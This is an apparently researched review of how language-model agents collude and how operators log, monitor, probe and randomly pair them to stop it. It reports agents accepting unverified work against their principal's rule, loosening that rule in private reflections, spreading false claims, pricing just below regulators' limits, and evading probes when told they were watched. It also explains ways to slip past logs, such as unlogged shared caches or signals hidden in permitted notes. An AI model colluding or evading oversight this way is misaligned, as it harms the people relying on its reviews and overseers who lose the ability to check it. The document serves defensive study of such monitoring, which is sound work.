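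The filter for outgoing data shows a similar pattern with images. Its developers tried fifteen ways of hiding information in text, pictures and sound, and the filter completely blocked every channel except an image's average brightness. It could only restrict that one, because removing the brightness would ruin the image. Brightness is part of what an image shows, much as the choice of fact is part of what a note means.

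A rewriter can also expose a hidden signal instead of destroying it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to track coin flips in code words, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The model's written reasoning helped a reader that didn't know the code only about 8% as much as it helped one that did.

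They then trained a paraphraser to close this gap without changing the answers of the reader that knew the code. It nearly closed the gap by making the text more useful to the reader that didn't know the code. A second paraphraser, trained without this goal, did not have this effect. An overseer might find such a translation more useful than a scrambled message, because it reveals what the agents were hiding. However, the experiment involved one model's reasoning in a toy task, and the training relied on a model already known to use a code.

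An operator might also use rewriting as a test. If the reviewer's verdicts change once the notes are reworded, the original wording may have carried a signal. Anwar and colleagues explain why a similar test, which Anthropic uses on its models' reasoning, is hard to interpret. A robust signal may survive paraphrasing, so unchanged results don't rule one out. Paraphrasing may also drop a legitimate step of the argument, which can change the results even when there was no signal.

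### When a message limit makes collusion pay

Limiting messages can also cause collusion by excluding evidence that an honest reviewer needs. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents check each other's work over ten episodes.

In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as finding a bug or extracting a record, and the system logs every tool call. The agents then exchange messages of at most 200 characters over five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after it receives the other's complete log, with nothing shortened, summarised or compressed. Afterwards, the agents learn their reward and whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private reflection that it keeps for later episodes.

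The logs typically run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, while five messages hold about 1,000 in total, so at most a third of a log gets through. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a version with two rounds of messages and logs of 2,000 to 24,000 characters, where an even smaller share gets through. In both versions, the rule allows no verdict except rejection, however good the work is.

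The reward goes the other way. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth, so accepting earns 10 when the partner's work is correct and rejecting earns 10 when it isn't. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting is worth 10*p* points on average and rejecting 10(1 − *p*). In Luo and colleagues' runs the agents were right 87% of the time:

- Accepting without the log: 10 × 0.87 = 8.7 points.
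- Rejecting, as the rule requires: 10 × 0.13 = 1.3 points.

Accepting has a higher expected reward whenever *p* is above one half. Each agent receives the points for both verdicts, so the expected reward is 17.4 points per episode if both accept and 2.6 if both follow the rule. The agents are instructed to maximise reward while complying with the rule, but under the message limit they can't do both.

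A fine for accepting faulty work would have to be very large to change this. Luo and colleagues consider a scheme where a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work brings an extra fine. Agents still benefit from accepting work without evidence unless the fine exceeds (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). The incentive to skip checking grows with the agents' accuracy, so this threshold rises from about 11 points when they are right 87% of the time to 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%.

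The base model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the rule in the first episode and then gradually abandoned it. Both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes, and by the sixth episode every agent had done so at least once. Typically, an agent rejected correct work, learned that its verdict was wrong, and wrote a reflection that loosened the rule. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". After such a reflection, the agent accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time. Once it had earned a reward that way, it did so again 98% of the time. More capable models colluded too. Across the ten models in the original study, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% to 85%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82%.

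This counts as collusion under the definition used here, because the agents jointly break their principal's rule and both gain from it. One could object that they need no deal, trust or threat, since accepting benefits each agent whatever its partner does, and that two agents that never thought about each other could end up doing the same. Cahyono regards accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow. The practice is still harmful, since the base agents accepted 21 of the 26 faulty pieces of work they reviewed under the limit.

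The limit had its effect only in combination with the reward. When Cahyono ran pairs under the same kind of limit without any reward, none of them colluded. Luo and colleagues also ran the game with messages long enough for the whole log. The complete log arrived in only half of all cases, although the agents could have sent it. The base model accepted the work in 92.0% of cases where the log arrived and in about 95% of cases where it didn't.

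The strict check had counted some of those logs as missing because of small differences in formatting. A more lenient check raises the share of complete logs to 63%, but the agents still accepted work about 95% of the time without a complete log. Widening the channel therefore let the agents accept work honestly but gave them little reason to do so. More encouragingly, Cahyono found that colluding pairs that learned full logs now fitted in the channel caught nearly all the faulty work planted for them.

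This suggests that the code-review company's system could give the reviewer the test log directly, outside the narrow channel, while keeping the writer's own notes short. The log would still reflect some of the writer's choices, since the writer decides which tools to call, but the reviewer would no longer have to choose between breaking the rule and rejecting good code.

### Training agents to wait for the evidence

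Luo and colleagues left the limit and the reward in place and changed the agents. Their method, PROVE, trains a model on a separate score that depends on evidence:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting scores higher when there is no log, no matter how often the partner is right, so nobody has to set a penalty. When there is a log, a correct verdict scores higher than refusing to look, so a model can't do best by rejecting everything. During training, only the score used to adjust the model's weights is different. The agents still see the original reward and learn that their rejections were "wrong".

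PROVE also credits each step according to the result it influences. A message is credited based on both agents' verdicts, and a reflection based on the agent's verdict in the next episode. Steps in which an agent solves its own task earn credit for a correct solution. Without this last kind of credit, task success after four rounds of training was 80.8% instead of 86.7%, and collusion was three times as common.

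After 192 training games of six episodes each, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0% on ten task sequences that the model had not trained on. The agents solved about as many tasks as before. Training with a 200-character limit also reduced collusion at other limits, from 40.0% to zero at 100 characters and from 51.7% to 1.7% at 400. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

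The trained agents were told they were wrong far more often because they kept rejecting. Even so, they loosened the rule in their reflections less than half as often as before, and they acted on only 9% of those reflections. The only collusive episode came after seven episodes of rejection, when one agent considered whether to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". This is more like an ordinary corrupt bargain than most of what the untrained agents did.

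The improvement was smaller when the full log could be sent. The share of verdicts that accepted without the full log fell from 47.5% to 33.0%, or from 35.0% to 21.0% under the lenient check. The method also needs a rule that a program can check, such as "the complete log arrived", and Luo and colleagues tested it on only one model in one environment. It is an open question whether training an agent on one such rule makes it follow another.

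Training also doesn't fix the review itself. The existing reviewer approves nearly everything, but under the message limit, a perfectly obedient reviewer rejects every piece of work, including the 87% that is correct. The company would still need to get the log to the reviewer.

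## What can message logs reveal, and when does watching change behaviour?

The reviewer needs the test log to give an honest verdict, and the company can use the same log to investigate if a bad change goes live. Someone can check whether the reviewer ran the tests, what the writer told the reviewer, and how often the two had worked together. How much a log reveals depends on what the operator records, whether the agents can alter it, and who reads it.

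### What a useful log holds

A log of messages alone would miss tacit collusion, because tacit colluders send none. The code-review company would need to record at least five things:

| Record | Example | What a reader could find |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The writer's original note and the restatement the reviewer saw | An open deal, or odd wording that the rewriting removed |
| Tool calls | The reviewer opened the file but never ran the tests | A verdict without evidence |
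| Actions and results | The reviewer approved a change that later turned out to have a hole | A pattern of bad approvals |
| Identities | The model, version and instance behind each step | A pair that keeps turning up together |
| Times | The approval came two seconds after the submission | The order of events, or a signal in the timing |

A reader needs to know the agents' identities to connect their records. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment in which Makins and others split an attack across several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

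If the agents can edit the log, a colluder can delete its own messages. Append-only storage prevents this by accepting new entries but no changes or deletions. An operator can also make tampering visible by storing a short fingerprint with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing entry 40 in a log of 1,000 then changes that entry's fingerprint and the 960 after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest one where the agents can't reach it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used an append-only log for their market experiment and also fingerprinted the rulebook, so that an auditor can check which version of the rules led to a fine.

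Append-only storage keeps log entries from being altered or deleted, but it doesn't ensure that they are true or that the log is complete. It is therefore safer for the software that delivers messages and runs tools to write the log than for the agents to do so.

*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes dividing log review between ordinary programs and language models. Programs check anything with a definite answer, such as whether a required step took place, because persuasive text in the log can't make them accept a violation. Language models look for harmful or suspicious content, but they can only raise an alert. People handle the cases that either escalates. Someone still has to act on the results. DeepMind's swarm produced a full record of complaints about cheating, but nobody read it until the run was over.

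Message logs are harder to read when the agents belong to several organisations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that law and privacy can limit how much data anyone may collect in one place. Each organisation may hold only half of a suspicious exchange.

### Must unsanctioned coordination leave a mismatch?

ElBendary makes a strong claim for logs: agents can't coordinate outside their permitted paths without leaving a detectable anomaly. The argument runs as follows:

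1. A contract defines every permitted interaction, and the system logs each one. A contract here is a specification that a program can check.
2. After a task, each agent submits the plan it followed, and a separate verifier compares the plan with the log.
3. If two agents coordinate through a permitted interaction, the log contains it and the verifier can examine it.
4. If they coordinate in any other way, the log has no entry for it, so the plan and the log disagree.

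The fourth step works only if the agent includes the forbidden interaction in its plan. Suppose the writer leaves a message for the reviewer in a shared cache that the system doesn't log. The writer then submits the plan "edit the file, run the tests, submit the change". The log contains the same three steps, so the verifier accepts the plan.

To catch the writer, the company would have to log everything the agents do, including every write to shared storage. The cache entry would then stand out, whatever the plan contained. Complete logging is a stronger assumption than the one ElBendary states, which is that agents can't tamper with the log, because a tamper-proof log can still have gaps.

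The third step has a different weakness. ElBendary treats coordination through a permitted interaction as visible, and therefore not covert. But a permitted note can contain a hidden signal, which will stay hidden when the note is logged. Agents that collude tacitly may also not need any extra interaction.

ElBendary describes these propositions as correctness arguments, not formal proofs, and leaves tests on real systems to future work. A weaker version of the claim seems right. If the operator logs every path, agents that use an unapproved one leave a record. That pushes colluders towards the approved paths, where the operator can limit and rewrite what they send.

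### Talking about collusion and acting on it

A complete log still has to be interpreted. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to interpret one, one based on the agents' actions and the other on their messages. They gave teams of language models cooperative tasks, such as dividing up software tickets or scheduling hospital patients. Each task had an explicit team score, so they could calculate how far the team fell short.

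This shortfall is called regret. If the best possible allocation of tickets is worth 100 points and the team scores 88, its regret is 12. In practice, the researchers often use the result of a run without collusion as the standard instead, because agents rarely find the best allocation even when they are honest.

Regret alone can't separate collusion from incompetence. The researchers therefore also calculate each agent's own regret: how much more it could have earned by changing its choice while everyone else's stayed the same. They average this for the suspected colluders and for the rest of the team, then subtract:

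coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the suspects

Suppose two suspects could each have earned 1 point more, while the other four agents could each have earned 5 more. The coalition advantage is 5 − 1 = 4. A high value means the suspects did well compared with their teammates, but it doesn't show that they intended to. The method also requires the auditor to know whom to suspect and what the ideal outcome is worth, and the code-review company would have neither piece of information ready.

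Nakamura and colleagues had a language model rate the agents' conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. They gave two agents in each team a private channel without telling them to collude, and compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but the message score rose by at least a point in only 2. When the two agents were told to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models.

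The researchers call the first result unprompted collusion, but the evidence for this is weak. If the private channel made no difference, coalition advantage would still rise in 11 or more of the 19 models by chance about one time in three. A second channel also lets two agents coordinate more, which could help them even if they aren't trying to harm the others. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. In one message they present as an example, an agent proposes that the pair "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which is what an operator would want.

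Comparing agents' messages with their actions is more informative. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose non-collusive actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". One reason is a lack of power. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often didn't. Another reason is poor coordination. In the ticket task, colluders who offered favours to win others over sometimes both went for the same ticket, and their regret grew by a factor of up to 2.77.

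Across the 19 models, coalition advantage and message score were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. So an operator who reads only messages may spend time on plans that had no effect and miss agents that gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious. The hospital result also suggests looking first at agents that control something the others need.

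### An audit that told the other agents

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether auditing a private channel reduces collusion. They used GPT-5.4-Mini agents in the ticket task and told two of them to collude. A monitor running the same model read the pair's private messages. The researchers ran each of 40 starting setups once with the monitor and once without. Average coalition advantage fell 89%, from 3.799 without the monitor to 0.417 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 6.1, so the audit probably helped, but its effect could be much smaller or larger than this average.

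When the monitor flagged a conversation, it also reported this on the public board, where the rest of the team could see it. The other agents could then stop believing the pair or claim the tickets the pair wanted. The colluders may also have given up after the report. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and it doesn't show that a log nobody acts on would have had any effect.

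The monitor's instructions were also to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it would affect the others. This rule works well when the pair is known to be colluding. In a normal team, the monitor would probably flag honest agents trying not to duplicate each other's work, such as those in the example above.

In another experiment, some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable for meetings. Without a reliable source to check, other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases. When the researchers showed every agent an unalterable record of the colleague's real availability, none believed the claim, although the colluding agents sent about as many false messages as before. A log can therefore reduce the harm from collusion even if nobody detects the colluders, as long as it contains the disputed fact and the other agents can read it.

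### Is being watched enough?

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had pairs of language-model agents set prices in a repeated market under passive logging or a stronger kind of oversight, either a hard veto or a rule that gave them one chance to revise a price. The estimated effect on an index of above-competitive pricing was −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for the revision rule.

These overall figures hide large differences between the three models:

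- **Claude Sonnet 4** moved to the competitive price under the veto. In its notes, it treated the regulator's limit as something it had discovered about the market.
- **DeepSeek-Chat V3** responded most to revision, which moved it past the competitive price. It treated the limit as a target to overshoot.
- **GPT-5.4 mini** kept its prices above the competitive level under every form of oversight. It treated the limit as a wall and stayed just below it.

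No single form of oversight worked best for all three models, and for GPT-5.4 mini even a veto wasn't enough. An agent that prices just below the limit obeys the rule as written while customers still overpay. An operator would have to test an oversight measure on the model it uses, and probably again after an update.

*Institutional AI* studied a different market. Monitoring with fines lowered the average grade of collusion there from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and worked far better than a written ban. An average of 1.8 is roughly "moderate", so enforcement eliminated most of the worst cases but left many milder ones.

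The monitor used the market's public results and didn't have to read any messages. One of its measures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. If two competing firms would split a product 60 to 40, the index is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If one firm takes 90% instead, the index rises to 0.82, an increase of 58%. On the researchers' scale, any increase above 50% counts as strong collusion.

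When the monitor found evidence of this kind, it escalated sanctions against the firm from a warning to fines and then to suspension. Firms could also earn back good standing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a per-round version of the earlier condition for deterrence, *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* its cost and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra 100 per round and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least 400. If building a case takes several rounds, the firms collect the extra profit in each of them, so the penalty should be higher.

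Each round, the firms also received a notice saying what the monitor was looking for and whether they were in the clear, under review or penalised. No group received notices without fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the fines. Together with Anto and Vazquez's results, the experiment suggests that operators shouldn't rely on watching alone, though neither study rules out that watching helps with some models.

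### When the record is honest and the prices are high

Many operators can also log an agent's reasoning or private notes. Anto and Vazquez compared three such records: the agent's notes to itself, its public justification for a price, and a form on which it declared its own conduct. The public justification sometimes left out strategic thinking that appeared in the notes, which they call cosmetic compliance. In other cases, the notes didn't make the strategy clear either. The form was the most reliable of the three, but each record served the agent's own purposes rather than an auditor's, and none consistently revealed how an agent had understood the rule.

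Agents can collude even when their stated reasoning is honest. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared the factors that pricing agents said they considered with the factors that drove their prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour most closely of the models tested, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level. A monitor looking for lies or secret plans would find nothing wrong with an agent that truthfully writes that it is keeping its price steady because its rival did the same.

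Logged prices also cannot settle whether the sellers have a cartel in the economists' sense. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that this depends on how each seller would respond if another undercut it. If no seller ever undercuts another, the log contains no such response. The sellers might be ready to retaliate, or they might not have discovered that a lower price would be more profitable.

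An operator can test whether agents retaliate against price cuts by forcing one to undercut the other, as Calvano and colleagues did with pricing programs. To do this with language models, the operator needs to save enough of each agent's state, including its memory and instructions, to restart it from a chosen round with one price changed. An ordinary message log doesn't contain enough information for such a restart. The test also covers only collusion that depends on retaliation, and customers can be overcharged without any retaliation.

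### Detectors that read activations

If messages and prices leave it unclear whether agents are colluding, an operator with access to the model can look at its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, with weights learned from examples of colluding and honest agents.

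Rose, Cullen and colleagues extended this from single agents to groups in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. Their method scores each agent and combines the scores. One rule uses the highest score, and another checks whether a few agents score differently from the rest. Neither is best in every case, because the monitor doesn't know how many agents are colluding or how strong the signal will be. A group of five agents has 26 possible coalitions of two or more, and a group of ten has 1,013.

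The researchers tested the method on NARCBench, a benchmark they built. They trained the probes on committee discussions, then applied them without further training to other situations, including a card game. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes the game as blackjack in which one agent counts cards and tells a partner through ordinary table talk when to raise its bets. The pair invents a new code before each game. For each of four openly available models, the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 at separating colluding games from honest ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

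Monitors that read the conversation did much worse than probes, which read a model's activations. A Claude Sonnet model given examples of collusion caught the collusion in 11 of 20 colluding games. According to Oxford Engineering, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including all the honest ones, when told to look for suspicious behaviour. The probes also take fairly little compute to run, but an operator that rents a closed model usually can't see its activations.

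A monitor that runs during a conversation also produces more false alarms the more often it checks. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest group, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of doing so at least once. Rose and colleagues describe a standard solution from statistics. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each message, it multiplies the score by how much more likely the observed activations would be if the agents were colluding than if they were honest. If it raises an alarm only when the score reaches 100, an honest group has at most a 1% chance of ever setting it off, however long the conversation. Seven messages that each double the score would trigger the alarm, since 2⁷ = 128. This guarantee holds only if the operator has an accurate model of how honest agents behave.

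The detectors worked only partly when agents colluded without being told to. In one environment where this happened, the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes mentioned the coordination, so reading the messages would hardly have helped either.

### What the probes detect

Mohsin and Rahman argue that results like those on NARCBench look better than they are. They found three problems.

NARCBench's main test scores a conversation after the committee has voted, when the outcome is already available to a monitor. A rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option scored 0.990 without using a model, but the same rule caught nothing before the vote.

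The second problem, already described, is that detectors respond to the instruction to collude and so flag agents that refuse it. Earlier tests couldn't reveal this because every colluder in them had received the instruction and no honest agent had. One detector flagged refusers almost as often as colluders, and also flagged 76% of agents coordinating honestly in private and 19% of agents with no special instructions. It was a reconstruction of AcMAS, a published detector whose code isn't public, so the original may behave differently.

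Mohsin and Rahman also trained a stronger probe, this time including refusers among its examples of innocent agents. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with a score of 1.00, but the score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction to collude from the text the model was processing. Even with the instruction in place, the probe flagged 59% of the cases in which agents were told to collude but did not act on the instruction.

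The third problem is that a probe's lead over monitors that read text may reflect how little the public record contains. In 57% of attempts at collusion, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret aim before the vote. The best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Most of the attempts with no public trace failed, but an operator would still want to know about them.

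A probe that detects an instruction can still be useful when the operator didn't write every instruction. For example, an attacker might slip one into a file that the agent reads. An agent may also acquire a harmful goal in training. When Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into a model and removed every written instruction, the probe still separated the affected agents from normal ones with a score of 0.995. But at its old alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the normal groups.

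Neither kind of monitor is better in every setting. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing on recordings of the mutual-review game by Shi, Zhang and Yang, where nobody had told the agents to collude. A simple word-counting program scored 0.89 on the same recordings, because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. An operator that can run both should probably do so.

Telling agents they were being watched also made the probes less effective. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, the share of collusion attempts the probe caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the probe. Most of the drop came from a general shift in the probe's scores, and resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of it. Agents trained against the probe, rather than just told to evade it, might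 do considerably better.

### Why most alarms can be false

Mohsin and Rahman trained one probe on agents' own choices, so it can't rely on the instruction. That makes it the closest to what an operator wants. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts in the committee task. Whether that is good enough depends on how common collusion is.

If the company monitors 100,000 interactions and 1 in 1,000 is collusive, there are 100 collusive interactions and 99,900 innocent ones. The probe catches 45 of the collusive interactions and wrongly flags 999 innocent ones, so only 45 of its 1,044 alarms, or about 4%, are correct. The table compares this with a stricter threshold, at which the probe caught 24% of attempts, and with a setting where collusion is far more common.

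| Collusive cases | Caught | False alarm rate | True alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 1% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 1% | 4,500 | 900 | 83% |

When only 4% of alarms are correct, the company can't reasonably shut down an agent because of one alarm, but it can use the alarm to decide which logs to read more closely. A second detector with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged cases, would raise the share of correct alarms to 67% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but it would cut the number of colluders caught from 45 to about 20. Two probes trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

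The false alarm rate can also change when the operator moves a detector to a new task. Mohsin and Rahman set a probe's threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on one of their two tasks, then applied the probe to the other. The actual rate was 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the reverse. At 4%, only about 1 alarm in 90 would be right in the first case in the table. The operator can correct this by resetting the threshold on honest interactions from the new task, if the operator knows which ones are honest.

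A log that identifies the agents can make a weak detector much more useful. Suppose 1 pair in 1,000 colludes every time it meets, each pair meets 20 times, and the company investigates only pairs with at least four alarms. A colluding pair would trigger nine alarms on average. Its chance of reaching four would be 99.5%, compared with about 1 in 23,000 for an honest pair. Around 96% of the pairs investigated would be colluding.

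That calculation assumes that an honest pair's false alarms are independent, which is optimistic. Mohsin and Rahman found that the probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents coordinating in private, and a pair that often did this would trigger it repeatedly. The method also relies on the same two agents meeting often. If the company paired agents at random, each pair would produce too few alarms for the count to be useful, and the company would have to count alarms for each agent instead.

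## Does random partner matching make collusion unstable?

Random pairing may reduce the number of colluding pairs, but it makes each one harder to catch by counting its alarms. Colluders that rarely meet have less reason to keep their promises to each other, and agents can't choose a friendly checker.

### Why colluders keep their promises

Suppose the company's agents review each other's code in pairs, and both agents in a pair have submitted flawed work. If both approve, each earns 3 points. If one approves and the other reports the flaw, the reporting agent earns 5 and the approving agent earns 0. If both report, each earns 1. Approving is collusion, and colluders would see reporting a partner that approves as betrayal.

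In a single game, an agent always earns more by reporting than by approving. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if its partner approves, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner reports. Self-interested agents therefore collude only if they care about later games. Economists describe how much an agent cares with the discount factor, δ, which is between 0 and 1. A point in the next game is worth δ points now, a point in the game after that is worth δ², and so on. For an agent that doesn't mind waiting, δ is the chance that there will be another game.

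Take two agents that always play each other, and suppose that each would answer a betrayal by never colluding with the other again. The values of the two options are:

- Staying loyal: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Betraying now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Loyalty pays at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

Now suppose the company draws the pairs by lot from a pool of *N* agents, and only the betrayed partner punishes. Betrayal still gains 2 points at once. In each later game, the betrayer has a 1 in *N* − 1 chance of meeting its victim and earning 1 point instead of 3, so it loses 2/(*N* − 1) points per game on average. Loyalty pays if the total future loss is at least as large as the gain:

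δ/(1 − δ) × 2/(*N* − 1) ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ (*N* − 1)/*N*.

| Agents in the pool | Discount factor needed | Further games an agent must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 21 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 51 | 0.98 | 50 |

In every row, the agent stays loyal only if it expects at least one more game with the partner it could betray. Random matching therefore undermines loyalty only if the pool is large compared with the number of games an agent expects to play. An agent due to review another 1,000 changes would stay loyal in any pool of up to 1,001 agents. The company could also make further games with the same partner less likely by shortening the agents' working lives or replacing a colluder's partner.

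None of this affects agents that have no wish to betray each other, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

### When the whole pool punishes

The calculation assumes that only the victim punishes. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a group can sustain cooperation among changing partners even if each member knows only what happened in its own games. Punishment spreads by contagion, because an agent that is betrayed then betrays everyone it meets, and its victims do the same. The number of betrayers can at most double in each round, so in a pool of 20 it takes at least five rounds to reach everyone, after which the first betrayer has nobody left to exploit.

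The threat of this collapse can keep agents colluding when the threat of retaliation by a single victim would not. With 20 agents and the payoffs above, sustaining collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.95 if only the victim punishes a betrayal, but about 0.84 is enough if betrayal spreads by contagion.

Hiding agents' identities stops a victim from singling out its betrayer, but it is not a reliable defence on its own because contagion works even when agents can't recognise each other. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that contagion can support cooperation without extreme patience and survives small amounts of noise.

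Contagion has a weakness that the company could exploit. Ellison noted that it would fail if even one player always betrayed, because that player would set off the collapse whatever the others did. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky proved more generally that when an unpredictable number of members of a large anonymous group always betray, cooperation of any kind becomes almost impossible, however patient the rest are.

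When a group already contains many agents that always betray, one more is hard to detect, so an agent has little reason to stay loyal. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how detectable a single agent's switch to constant betrayal would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the group contains one constant betrayer on average, the figure is about 0.37. It falls to 0.13 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred.

An honest reviewer in a pool of colluders is such a constant betrayer, because it reports every flaw it sees. A company with some honest agents could therefore make collusion unstable by mixing them in and keeping their number secret. If the colluders knew the number, they could notice when there was one more betrayal than the honest agents would account for. But the theorem is about very large groups, so it doesn't guarantee this result for a team of twenty.

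For random matching to make collusion unstable, colluders also mustn't be able to identify the honest agents. If agents can look up how a partner behaved before, they can collude with those that colluded and avoid the rest. Hiding the company's own records may not be enough, because agents can offer evidence about themselves. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies anonymous players who choose whether to disclose signals of their past actions. It finds that players with intermediate expected lifespans can sustain some cooperation in games where cooperating is less attractive when the partner also cooperates. The game above is of this kind, since betrayal gains 2 points against a partner that approves and only 1 against a partner that reports.

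*Lecture 17* (2023), from a course at Northwestern University, cites a later result by Sugaya and Wolitzky that players can also cooperate again, despite the constant betrayers, if they can send non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Random matching therefore works best when the company also hides identities and records and limits what the agents can tell each other.

### Do language models behave as the theory predicts?

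No published experiment seems to have tested random matching as a measure against collusion among language-model agents. The nearest evidence comes from games in which cooperation is desirable.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four games in which each player does better by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 in one-off games and 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly. When each model was randomly given a new partner every round and shown that partner's recent record, the average was 0.32. It was 0.23 when the models also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

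Changing partners reduced cooperation by about half, from 0.59 to 0.32, even though the agents could see how their partners had behaved. Both figures have wide margins of error, at about 0.14. The experiment did not test repeated random matching with hidden records, which is the setup a company worried about collusion would want to use.

The models' behaviour only partly fits the theory. With fixed partners, varying the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the example above. This is consistent with the theory, because both values are above its threshold of 0.5 for that game. But with random partners, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They don't seem to have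 worked out the value of future dealings in the way the derivation assumes, so a company shouldn't rely on the derivation's exact thresholds.

Fixed partnerships look even riskier when an operator keeps replacing lower-scoring models with higher-scoring ones. In a simulation of that process, cooperation between fixed partners rose to 0.99. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the same simulation for random matching.

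Some models hardly respond to a change of partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people from an earlier experiment. The people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions, and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). This is weak evidence because the study was a small school project, and its changing-partner condition used a single agent without memory as the opponent. But it illustrates a possible problem, which is that removing the prospect of future dealings won't stop a model that cooperates by habit.

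### Losing the choice of checker

Random matching also makes colluders less likely to be paired, however patient the agents are. Suppose 5 of the company's 50 agents would collude. A colluding writer that knows who the other colluders are and can choose its reviewer will always choose one of them. If the company instead picks the reviewer at random from the other agents, the chance of getting a colluder is (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *k* is the number of colluders and *N* is the number of agents. Here that is 4/49, or about 8%. If the company picks both the writer and the reviewer at random, the chance that both are colluders is *k*(*k* − 1)/(*N*(*N* − 1)), or about 0.8%.

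When the company draws 25 pairs per round, about one round in five will include at least one pair of colluders, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds is 89%. A colluding writer that learns who its reviewer is before submitting can behave well until it is paired with another colluder, so the company should draw the reviewer only after the writer has submitted its change.

The writer then has to gamble on who the reviewer will be. If honest reviewers catch 90% of holes, a flawed change is caught 83% of the time (45/49 × 0.9). By the earlier condition for deterrence, the attempt becomes unprofitable if getting caught brings a loss of about a fifth of the gain. If two randomly drawn reviewers had to approve the change, the chance that both were colluders would be 0.5%.

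This argument depends on colluders being a minority. If the 50 agents are copies of one model that would approve such a change, *k* equals *N* and any checker drawn will collude.

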